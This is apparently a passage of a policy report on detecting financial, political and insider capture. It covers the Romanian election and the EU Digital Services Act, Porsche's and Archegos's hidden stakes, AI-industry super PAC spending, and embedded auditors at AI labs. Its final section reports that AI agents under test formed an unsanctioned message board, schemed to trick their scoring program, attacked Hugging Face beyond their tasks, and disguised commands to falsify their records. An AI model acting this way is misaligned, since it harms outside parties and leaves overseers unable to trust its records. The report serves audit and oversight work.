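The European Union's main legal tool is the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. The European Commission can demand internal information and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. On 17 December 2024, more than three weeks after the first round, the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of the Romanian election (Fortune, 2024).

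The law also lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data. They apply to a national regulator, but only the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base can send the formal request. The platform can then propose changes, which may lead to mediation before the platform hands over any data.

*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) uses Romania's election to examine how researchers might get data from platforms. Researchers could ask for TikTok data on fake accounts, undisclosed influencer deals and gifts during live broadcasts. But they must specify the data they want without knowing what TikTok holds, and show that their project concerns a systemic risk, a term the law leaves vague. Goanta and colleagues also warn that applications could overwhelm the regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands, where most large platforms have their EU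 base.

Data access is therefore more useful for studying an operation afterwards than for stopping one. Romania's campaign lasted only a month, so an application made on its first day would probably still have been under review on polling day.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks information manipulation by foreign states. Its Rapid Alert System lets EU governments share findings, and its analysts distinguish a state's official channels from outlets it controls and from accounts with looser ties to it. These distinctions help with attribution, but the service covers only foreign interference. When a Romanian businessman pays Romanian influencers, the national electoral authority has to notice first, and investigators may not establish the foreign link needed to involve the EU service until late in the process.

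The United States dismantled much of its own monitoring in 2025:

- **February:** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with social media companies. The cybersecurity agency CISA suspended its work on election disinformation.
- **April:** Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda abroad.
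- **August:** Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which brought together the intelligence agencies' findings.

Rubio accused his department's office of helping to censor Americans, and Gabbard said the center duplicated other work. No single body has replaced these units. Gabbard assigned the center's core functions to other parts of her office, and the FBI can still investigate individual crimes. Platforms, AI companies, universities and journalists continue to look for influence operations, but they cannot intercept a foreign government's messages or compel a bank to reveal who paid for an operation.

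The change also makes it harder for allies to agree on what they have found. In February 2026 the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) accused the Commission of pressuring platforms to restrict speech worldwide. The accompanying report used TikTok's internal documents to challenge the account of Russian interference in Romania. Dumitrescu's *US House of Representatives* reports that Dan replied that NATO, the EU and the United Kingdom had documented Russian interference well.

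## Hidden shareholdings: Porsche and Volkswagen, and Archegos

TikTok had records of the payments in Romania long before the public heard of them, and banks had similar records of two large financial positions. In October 2008 the carmaker Porsche revealed that it had a claim on about 74% of Volkswagen's voting shares. In March 2021 Archegos, a New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, collapsed days after its exposure to the stock market passed $160 billion.

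Neither case involved AI. Porsche openly wanted control of Volkswagen, while Archegos seems to have wanted only profit. Both cases test whether outsiders notice large financial positions, which they would need to do to catch financial capture early.

### How a contract can hide a stake

Investors must disclose large shareholdings in listed companies, which gives the market warning of possible takeovers. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's shares must generally report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, which publishes the report. In Germany, reporting starts at 3%. In 2008 both countries' rules covered shares and rights to obtain shares, but usually not contracts that only paid out cash.

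In one such contract, a total return swap, a bank pays the investor any gain on a block of shares, and the investor pays the bank any loss plus interest. In an example from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), a client deposits $5,000 to get exposure to $25,000 worth of shares. The deposit, called the margin, protects the bank if the client cannot pay.

| | Buying the shares with a loan | Total return swap |
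|---|---|---|
| Shares rise to $28,000 | Client gains $3,000, less interest | Client gains $3,000, less interest |
| Shares fall to $22,000 | Client loses $3,000, plus interest | Client loses $3,000, plus interest |
| Who owns the shares | The client | The bank, if it buys them |

The bank normally buys $25,000 of the shares itself, so its gains on the shares cancel its losses on the swap. Anyone who looks up the company's main shareholders finds the bank, not the client.

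If the client stops paying, the bank can sell the shares and keep the margin. A 20% margin covers a 20% fall in the price. With a 7.5% margin, the bank starts losing money once the price has fallen by more than 7.5%.

### Porsche reveals its hand

Part of Porsche's position was public. On 16 September 2008 it raised its holding to 35.14% of Volkswagen's voting shares and repeated that it wanted more than 50%, according to Porsche SE's *Porsche increases its VW Stake to 35.14 per cent* (2008). On Sunday 26 October, Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) disclosed the rest of the position, which had reached 42.6% in shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%. Porsche aimed to reach 75% in 2009 and then sign a domination agreement, a German contract that lets a parent company give binding instructions to another company's managers.

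The options protected Porsche against a rising share price. Suppose it had an option with a strike price of €200 and the share rose to €300. The bank would pay Porsche the €100 difference. Porsche would still have to buy the share on the market for €300, but its net cost would be €200 plus the price of the option.

Banks that sell such options often buy the shares to protect themselves. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20% of Volkswagen, so if the banks had bought shares to match all of Porsche's options, only about 6% remained for everyone else. Short sellers, who had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, rushed to buy. The price rose from about €210 on the Friday before the announcement to more than €1,000 on the Tuesday after it.

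Porsche said it made the disclosure so that short sellers could settle their positions "without rush". Three days later, Porsche SE's *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008) blamed short sellers for the price movements and offered to settle options on up to 5% of the shares, which would let the banks sell shares they no longer needed.

Porsche had earlier denied that it was aiming for 75%. Prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, and its former finance chief, Holger Härter, with market manipulation, but a Stuttgart court acquitted both in 2016.

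No regulator had uncovered the position. The banks that sold the options knew about their own contracts, but the public learned the total only when Porsche chose to publish it. Volkswagen and the German authorities then had at least two months' warning, because Porsche did not plan to reach 75% before 2009, but the short sellers had no warning.

Financial constraints stopped Porsche before any regulator did. Late in 2008 it ruled out buying more Volkswagen shares at "ridiculous prices", DW reported. In 2009 it wrote down the value of its options and agreed to sell Qatar the options on about 17% of Volkswagen's voting shares, according to SWF Institute's *Qatar acquires stake in Porsche SE and majority of options*. Volkswagen eventually bought Porsche's car-making business, but the holding company controlled by the Porsche and Piëch families kept a majority of Volkswagen's votes.

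### Archegos: a dozen banks, each with one piece

Archegos was exempt from many of the reporting rules for hedge funds because it was a family office, a firm that manages one family's money. It also deliberately stayed below the 5% threshold, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022). Its chief risk officer, Scott Becker, circulated a daily report that compared its shareholdings with the threshold. When a holding came close to 5%, Archegos generally switched from buying shares to entering swaps.

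American investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must also report their holdings every quarter. Hwang never filed such a report, apparently because the swaps left the shares on the banks' books (Fortune, 2021).

The firm grew very quickly:

| Date | Archegos's own capital | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion |
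| 22 March 2021 | Over $36 billion | Over $160 billion |

Much of the growth came from a feedback loop. When Archegos entered a swap, the bank bought the shares, which helped push up the price. The higher price gave Archegos a gain, which it could use as margin for more swaps. When an analyst at the firm asked Hwang in June 2020 whether a rise in the share price of the media company ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, he replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying."

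By late March 2021, Archegos's shares and swaps together equalled more than half of ViacomCBS's shares and more than 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company. Archegos had spread its swaps over about a dozen banks. If it had divided its GSX position equally among twelve banks, each would have seen a position equal to about 6% of the company's shares.

#### The clue in the list of shareholders

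The banks' own purchases showed up in disclosures of GSX's largest shareholders. An employee at one of the banks noticed that most of these shareholders were banks and other financial institutions, as they would be if those banks had sold swaps to Archegos. The employee worried that Archegos might have a claim on almost 20% of the company, but the true figure was about 59% from swaps alone.

Archegos's head trader, William Tomita, told the employee that the banks must be holding the shares for other clients. The bank accepted this and let Archegos buy more. A second bank asked Tomita the same question around December 2020 and got the same false answer.

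Archegos often told its banks that its largest position was worth 35% of its capital. By February 2021 the true figure was over 70%. The banks couldn't check, because each could see little or nothing of the others' contracts with Archegos. Outsiders couldn't tell from the list of shareholders whether the banks had one large client or fifty small ones.

#### What Credit Suisse knew

Credit Suisse could see the danger without the other banks' records. Its staff tracked how much the bank might lose if Archegos defaulted, using a measure called potential exposure and another based on hypothetical market crashes. Both measures went far over their limits.

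| Date | Warning | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure is more than ten times its $20 million limit | Kept the margin unchanged |
| July 2020 | Estimated loss in a crash reaches $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Later switched to a milder imagined crash, in which Archegos still broke the limit |
| September 2020 | A new oversight committee discusses Archegos | Set no deadline and did not discuss it again for almost six months |
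| February 2021 | Staff calculate that existing rules for Archegos's other account would require $3 billion more margin | Proposed milder rules requiring about $1.3 billion, which Archegos ignored |
| 8 March 2021 | The committee hears that Archegos has $20 billion of positions, against $5 billion for the next-largest swap client | Allowed more weeks for negotiation |

Between 11 and 19 March the bank even paid Archegos $2.4 billion, which Archegos was entitled to withdraw because its positions had gained value.

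The delay had several causes. The bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and staff no longer trusted the figure, so they treated a correct warning as probably false. The trading side also feared losing Archegos as a client. In 2019, it had cut Archegos's margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5% after Archegos pointed to a competitor's lower rates. When risk staff later suggested asking for another $1 billion, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business."

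Junior staff did raise concerns. One analyst complained in 2020 that a salesperson still learning the job was running the unit that monitored Archegos. In February 2021 the analyst worried that other banks held the same positions and that a demand for more margin could force Archegos to sell everything. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March, two days before it defaulted.

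Credit Suisse therefore had about eleven months between the first large breach and the default. Its swap contracts let it demand more margin at three days' notice, so W was far longer than R by the standard used for weapons plants. The bank still failed because nobody with the authority to act did so.

#### Four days in March

After the market closed on 22 March 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares. Its share price fell, and the banks demanded more margin from Archegos. Archegos added another $2.6 billion of exposure to try to prop up its largest holdings, but its capital shrank from $36.2 billion to $9.2 billion in three days. On 26 March Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default and began selling.

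Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, and the banks together allegedly lost more than $10 billion, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*. International Business Times reported that Becker and Tomita pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

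### A profitable position is not the power to compel

Porsche's power over Volkswagen came mainly from shares it had disclosed. Its public stake of 35.14% gave it a lasting majority at Volkswagen's annual meeting, because many other shareholders did not vote. Porsche SE's *Porsche concludes mandatory offer* (2008) described this as de facto control. Porsche's hidden options carried no votes, but they earned €6.83 billion in the business year 2007/08, about four-fifths of the company's profit, according to *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* (2009).

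Even a 75% stake might not have given Porsche everything it wanted, because a special law on Volkswagen let Lower Saxony block major decisions with its 20% stake. Porsche was counting on the European Commission to challenge that law.

Archegos had a larger position but less power. A swap gives the client no vote, and ViacomCBS's widely traded shares were non-voting. On 25 March Archegos asked its banks to hold off while it sold its positions slowly. The banks refused, which suggests that its size gave it no power to compel them.

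The danger is that an investor can turn a hidden swap position into a voting stake before the public hears of it. When the swap ends, the bank no longer needs its shares and may be willing to sell them to the client. In 2021 the client would then have had ten days to report a stake above 5%. The SEC has since cut this to five business days.

The investor would need far more money, though, because it would have to pay for the shares in full or find a lender. Archegos's $36 billion would have bought less than a quarter of its positions. A monitor looking for financial capture should therefore focus on investors with both large swaps and the money to convert them into shares, which would narrow the search considerably.

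Debts and contracts can also give someone power over a company without any shares in it. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that EU law defines control as the ability to impose decisions on a company, and recognises that someone may have it without owning any part of the company. Such control is harder to spot because there is no percentage to compare with a threshold.

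### Which gaps have closed

Europe has largely closed the gap that Porsche used. Germany began requiring disclosure of large cash-settled positions in 2012, and a 2013 EU directive extended the principle to the other member states. An investor who copied Porsche's strategy in Germany today would have to disclose the options once they reached 5%.

The United States considered a similar step and dropped it. In December 2021 the SEC proposed rule 10B-1, which would have required investors to report large swap positions promptly. The SEC would have made the reports public, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*. The rule was meant to reveal positions like Archegos's $28.6 billion position in ViacomCBS. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, stating only that it no longer intended to issue final rules (*Withdrawal of Proposed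 Regulatory Actions*, 2025).

Since November 2021, dealers have had to report individual swaps to data repositories that the SEC can search, so its staff could add up one client's positions across several banks. The banks still cannot do this, and neither can the companies whose shares the client is betting on.

#### Who owns the company?

A register of beneficial owners would not have exposed Hwang's positions, because everyone already knew that he ran Archegos. It would be more useful with a company like Megaspeed, which changed owners just as the export rules tightened.

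In March 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted all companies created in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners (FinCEN, 2025). It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury will also delete the information that Americans had already filed.

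Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without compromising national security. Most small firms are harmless, so the old rule produced a lot of paperwork for each useful lead. But the exemption depends on where a company was created, not on who owns it. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still name their foreign owners, while a foreign investor who sets up a new American company does not have to report to the network.

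EU countries kept their registers but restricted who can read them. The EU opened them to the public in 2018, and in November 2022 its highest court ruled that unrestricted access violated privacy. Under rules from 2024, a reader must show a "legitimate interest", such as work against money laundering. Journalists, campaigners and academics in that field get general access without having to justify each search, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

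The court has since confirmed both halves of this compromise. In May 2026 it accepted access for people with a legitimate interest (Kanstinger, 2026, *ECJ*). *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) then rejected a Latvian law that let anyone download the personal details of all shareholders in public limited companies. The details included identity numbers and contact addresses, so the 17 small shareholders who complained had good reason to fear misuse.

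Public access to ownership registers was still useful. In 2018 Czech campaigners used Slovakia's open register to show that their prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Because the register was public, they could search it without first persuading an official that the search was worthwhile.

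Many governments have been slow to provide even the restricted access. On 25 September 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. According to *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026), these states had missed deadlines for the new access rules or had failed to report what they had done. They had until 25 November to reply.

Even a complete register could miss some owners. A shareholder generally counts as a beneficial owner from 25%, so five allies with 20% each could stay off the register unless someone recognised that they were acting together. The Commission must consider a lower threshold for riskier types of company by July 2029. Companies also have 28 days to report a change of owner, which is long enough for a new owner to replace the board before appearing on the register.

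### What AI would change

Hwang needed employees to hide his position. Becker tracked the thresholds and, together with Tomita and the finance chief, Patrick Halligan, misled the banks. Two of the three later helped prosecutors. An AI system could monitor thresholds in hundreds of companies, divide trades among banks and draft plausible answers to the banks' questions. Someone repeating Hwang's scheme might then have fewer accomplices who could testify, as Forethought expects for coups. The banks would still have their contracts, though, so the financial traces would remain.

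AI would give the monitors limited help, because a spreadsheet is enough to add up a client's positions at twelve banks. The hard part in 2021 was getting the figures from all twelve, and at Credit Suisse it was persuading managers to act on the bank's own figure.

American rules on AI in finance have not filled this gap. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive data analytics with their customers, but it withdrew them together with the swap proposal. The proposed rules dealt with conflicts of interest, so they would have done little to expose a hidden position.

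Shareholding disclosures, such as 5% filings and registers of beneficial owners, also would not reveal a bank's dependence on a single AI supplier. A bank supervisor would have to ask which suppliers the bank could not replace and how long it could operate without them.

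## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

Election spending in the United States leaves a much better public record than Archegos's swaps did. Before the November 2026 midterms, AI companies, their investors and their staff spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would sit in Congress and write the rules for AI. This spending was lawful, mostly visible and not coercive. It tests how soon outsiders can learn who is paying to shape the bodies that regulate an industry, and whether they could tell ordinary politics from the start of financial capture.

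### Who paid, and what they got

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. It backs Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. A rival network, Public First, favors tighter regulation and operates through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

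The table combines Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* with three pages from the AI publication Transformer: *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. All four draw on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Public First Action, a nonprofit, about $24 million; Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
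| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Candidates | 50 | 16 |
| Largest effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Meta's groups worked mainly in state elections, which have their own reporting rules. By June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, had counted $1.9 million in spending in states including Texas and Illinois. Two other Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant at the time.

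Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan and lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom neither network had backed. Fortune (2026) counted more groups and put the AI money in the race at $27 million. It quoted Lasher as telling the two companies behind the money, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

American Mission did better in Texas, where three of its candidates won Republican nominations. It paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting one of them, Chris Gober, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

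Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a November race was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reported her loss in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

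Success rates are a poor guide to a super PAC's influence because it can raise its rate by backing safe candidates. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* with the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Even a win in a competitive race does not prove that the money decided the result.

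### From donor to advert

Super PACs have to disclose their adverts much sooner than their donors' names. They must report a large advertising purchase for or against a candidate within 48 hours of the advert's release, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before the vote. The report lists the candidate, the amount and the firm that received the payment. Donors' names appear only in periodic reports, filed monthly or quarterly in an election year and half-yearly in other years, with extra reports around elections.

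One donation shows how the two kinds of report relate to each other. The dates come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) and Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

| Date | Event | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman gives Leading the Future $12.5 million | 30 January 2026, after 140 days |
| 15 December 2025 | Leading the Future passes $5 million to Think Big | 30 January 2026, after 46 days |
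| 12–14 February 2026 | Think Big releases about $198,000 worth of digital adverts and leaflets against Bores | 14 February 2026, within two days |
| 23 June 2026 | Bores loses the primary | The same night |

Voters could therefore have known about Brockman's donation almost five months before the primary, but not whether it paid for these adverts, because Leading the Future pools its donors' money.

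The money for Bores arrived later, and voters learned less about it before the vote. Four Anthropic employees gave Public First a total of $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The next day the committee passed $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was buying television and online adverts for Bores on 15 June. Pre-election reports cover donations only up to 20 days before the vote, in this case 3 June, so the employees' names came out in the July reports, about three weeks after Bores lost, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes.

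A donor can therefore stay unknown until after a vote by giving late. The same was true in November, when donations made after 14 October did not have to be disclosed until 3 December, a month after the election.

The filings are also easy to misread. Leading the Future's report lists a donation from Andreessen Horowitz, then attributes the same money to the firm's two founders. An FEC complaint by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists the firm's $50 million and the founders' $50 million separately, which apparently explains its total of more than $125 million for the network. If that money is counted only once, the donations listed in the complaint come to about $75 million.

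### What the filings leave out

The largest gap is that some nonprofits can campaign without naming their donors. Public First Action supplied about four-fifths of the outside money that its network's super PACs had reported by the end of September. It told Axios in June that it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic, its only publicly known donor at the time, had given $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections. If the nonprofit kept to that condition, other, undisclosed donors paid for most of the campaign for Bores. Anthropic's gift may still have helped indirectly by freeing other donations for election work.

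Leading the Future is more open about its main donors, but it also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, cites a WIRED investigation that found the nonprofit had paid social media influencers for posts without disclosing the payments. FEC filings record the $500,000 that Leading the Future gave Build American AI in October 2025, but not what the nonprofit did with it.

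A second gap is where the money leaves the super PAC. Think Big and American Mission each paid over 90% of their spending to a single firm. The two firms were formed on the same day, 30 October 2025, and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center alleges that they are shells concealing who made and placed the adverts. By October, payments through such firms had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. The FEC has not publicly ruled on the complaint.

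The platforms' own advert archives let researchers recover part of the missing information. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advert for Gober in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior". Neither advert would have given a voter much reason to guess that the AI industry was behind it.

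Companies also have ways to influence politicians that don't involve elections:

- **Lobbying.** Meta spent $26.29 million on it in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is about two-thirds of what Leading the Future spent on candidates. Lobbyists report their clients, fees and subjects every quarter, but not what they said to which official.
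- **Promises of jobs or investment.** A company that offers to build a data centre in a politician's district has nothing to file with the FEC. It will usually announce the project, because it wants the credit, but no public record would reveal a private understanding about how the politician should vote.

### Adverts made with AI

Any campaign can use AI to make an advert, whoever its donors are, and FEC filings don't show whether it did. For example, Think Big's report on the adverts against Bores lists the purchases only as digital advertising or direct mail.

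Counting such adverts therefore requires examining the adverts themselves. Researchers can easily find a labelled video but may not recognise a convincing unlabelled one, so a count will tend to overstate how common disclosure is.

Disclosure rules differ by state, so a missing label is not always illegal. Unlike the covert accounts on Reddit, a super PAC's advert must name its sponsor, so a misled voter or a rival at least knows whom to challenge.

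### Participation in politics, or the start of capture?

Defenders of the spending can point out that companies have a legitimate interest in laws that affect them, and that oil and drug companies have long spent money on elections too. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others funded opponents of regulation, according to WYSU (2026). Leading the Future told Axios that it wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The two networks also worked against each other, and voters often rejected their candidates. White found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the side backed by AI and crypto money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

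Critics reply that money can change policy without winning elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a few very rich donors drown out everyone else, and cites a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. White thinks crypto's power in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. If the same is true of AI, the $8.2 million spent against Bores may have made other legislators afraid to propose a bill like his. Leading the Future's network reported $34 million in unspent cash in October, which it could use against them later. Competition between the networks is only partly reassuring, because critics suspect that Anthropic is also seeking rules that suit its business.

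In *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), the economists Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann defined state capture as shaping laws and regulations through illicit private payments to officials. They called it influence when firms did so without such payments. By this definition, nothing in the FEC filings is capture.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, defines capture more broadly, as an industry repeatedly and deliberately turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This definition does not require bribes, and lawful donations could contribute to capture. But a critic would have to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move.

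Capture can take years to establish, as it did in South Africa. Judge Raymond Zondo's inquiry, which sat from 2018 to 2022, concluded that the Gupta family used its closeness to President Jacob Zuma to gain contracts from state companies and influence over appointments. Mcebisi Jonas testified that in 2015, when he was deputy finance minister, one of the Gupta brothers offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand. The Guptas and Zuma denied wrongdoing. Intelligence chiefs had wanted to investigate the family in 2011, but their minister stopped them, and the inquiry's final report came eleven years later. A register of donations would not have revealed most of this, because the evidence lay in appointments, contracts and blocked investigations.

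The same kinds of evidence could help separate influence from capture in the United States.

| What to check | More like ordinary influence | More like capture |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Members vote as they promised before the money came | Members change sides after a network attacks a colleague |
| Drafting | Officials publish and weigh proposals from many groups | Officials copy one company's text and conceal its origin |
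| Appointments | Critics of the industry can still become regulators | A company can choose or remove the officials who supervise it |
| Enforcement | Agencies investigate donors and their rivals alike | Investigations of donors stop without a stated reason |
| Payments | Money goes to campaigns | Money goes secretly to officials or their families |

Votes are the easiest of these to observe, but the members elected in November do not take their seats until January 2027. Even then, comparing the members Leading the Future backed with other members could mislead, because the group chooses candidates who already share its views and would probably vote its way without its money. A better test would be whether members who supported state AI laws before the campaign against Bores now vote to override them. If many did, and could give no other reason for the change, the critics' case would be much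 stronger.

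## Independent auditors inside AI companies

No public record shows how an AI company uses its own strongest models, though campaign filings can show which politicians its money supports. An executive who used one of these models to plan a blackmail campaign or break into a rival's network would not need to buy chips, open fake accounts or hire staff. The work would run on computers the company already owns, alongside thousands of legitimate jobs.

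Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and a few insiders divert 1% of them to their own work. At the rate Epoch AI found at Colossus, those 5,000 chips would draw about 7 MW out of 700 MW. If the insiders' work displaced other work, the site's total power consumption would not change. Satellites and grid meters would not detect the diversion, so an auditor would have to examine the company's internal records.

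| Record | What it can reveal | How an insider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Who may use which model, and with which safeguards switched off | Borrow a colleague's account |
| Computing ledger | How many chips each project uses | Give the project a false name |
| Logs | What people asked for and what the models did | Delete or edit entries |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped a model | Leave a training run out |

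Auditors learn most by checking these records against one another. The 500,000 chips provide 12 million chip-hours a day. If logged jobs account for 11.4 million and idle or broken chips for 0.5 million, then 100,000 chip-hours are missing, equivalent to about 4,200 chips running all day. BC Hydro used the same kind of subtraction to look for stolen electricity. The totals would still match if someone had logged a secret job as routine testing, so auditors would also need to inspect a sample of jobs and question the staff who ran them.

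### Who got in, and on what terms

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, what it called employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

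OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company on narrower assignments. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

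| Assessor | Assignment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | First phase covers one run |
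| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI keeps in-house |

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It can also ask for non-public information to be redacted. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both groups may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

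None of OpenAI's four assignments is about who commands the models. Apollo, for example, is looking for models that defy their developers' intentions, but a model that an executive had deliberately made loyal to himself would be doing what one of its developers intended. METR's wider access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of coming across such a scheme, but its published reviews there concern the dangers of misbehaving models and automated research.

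### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was outside their assigned tasks. The incident is a test case for whether people can tell what AI systems are doing inside a company, although it was not an attempt to seize power.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' behaviour. The dates below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

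| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another start an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 join within hours. |
| 10 July | Most messages now concern ways to trick the program that scores the agents. |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins. |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end, and the attack winds down. |
| 29 July | The outside investigators arrive at OpenAI. |
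| 26 August | METR publishes its report. |

Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

Anyone reading the agents' messages or written reasoning would have seen the signs. One agent reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor who found the board on its first evening would have had more than two days before the attack, ample time to stop the test. METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, so the report is a better guide to what the agents did than to who at the company first noticed, or when. METR did not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, so the end of the attack is not evidence that anyone intervened.

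The agents also worked on falsifying their own records, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, always on a small scale. Auditors therefore need logs stored where the AI systems being recorded cannot change them.

Even willing companies may struggle to hand over a complete record. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, but a small fraction of the agents' activity was still missing. Each transcript was so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

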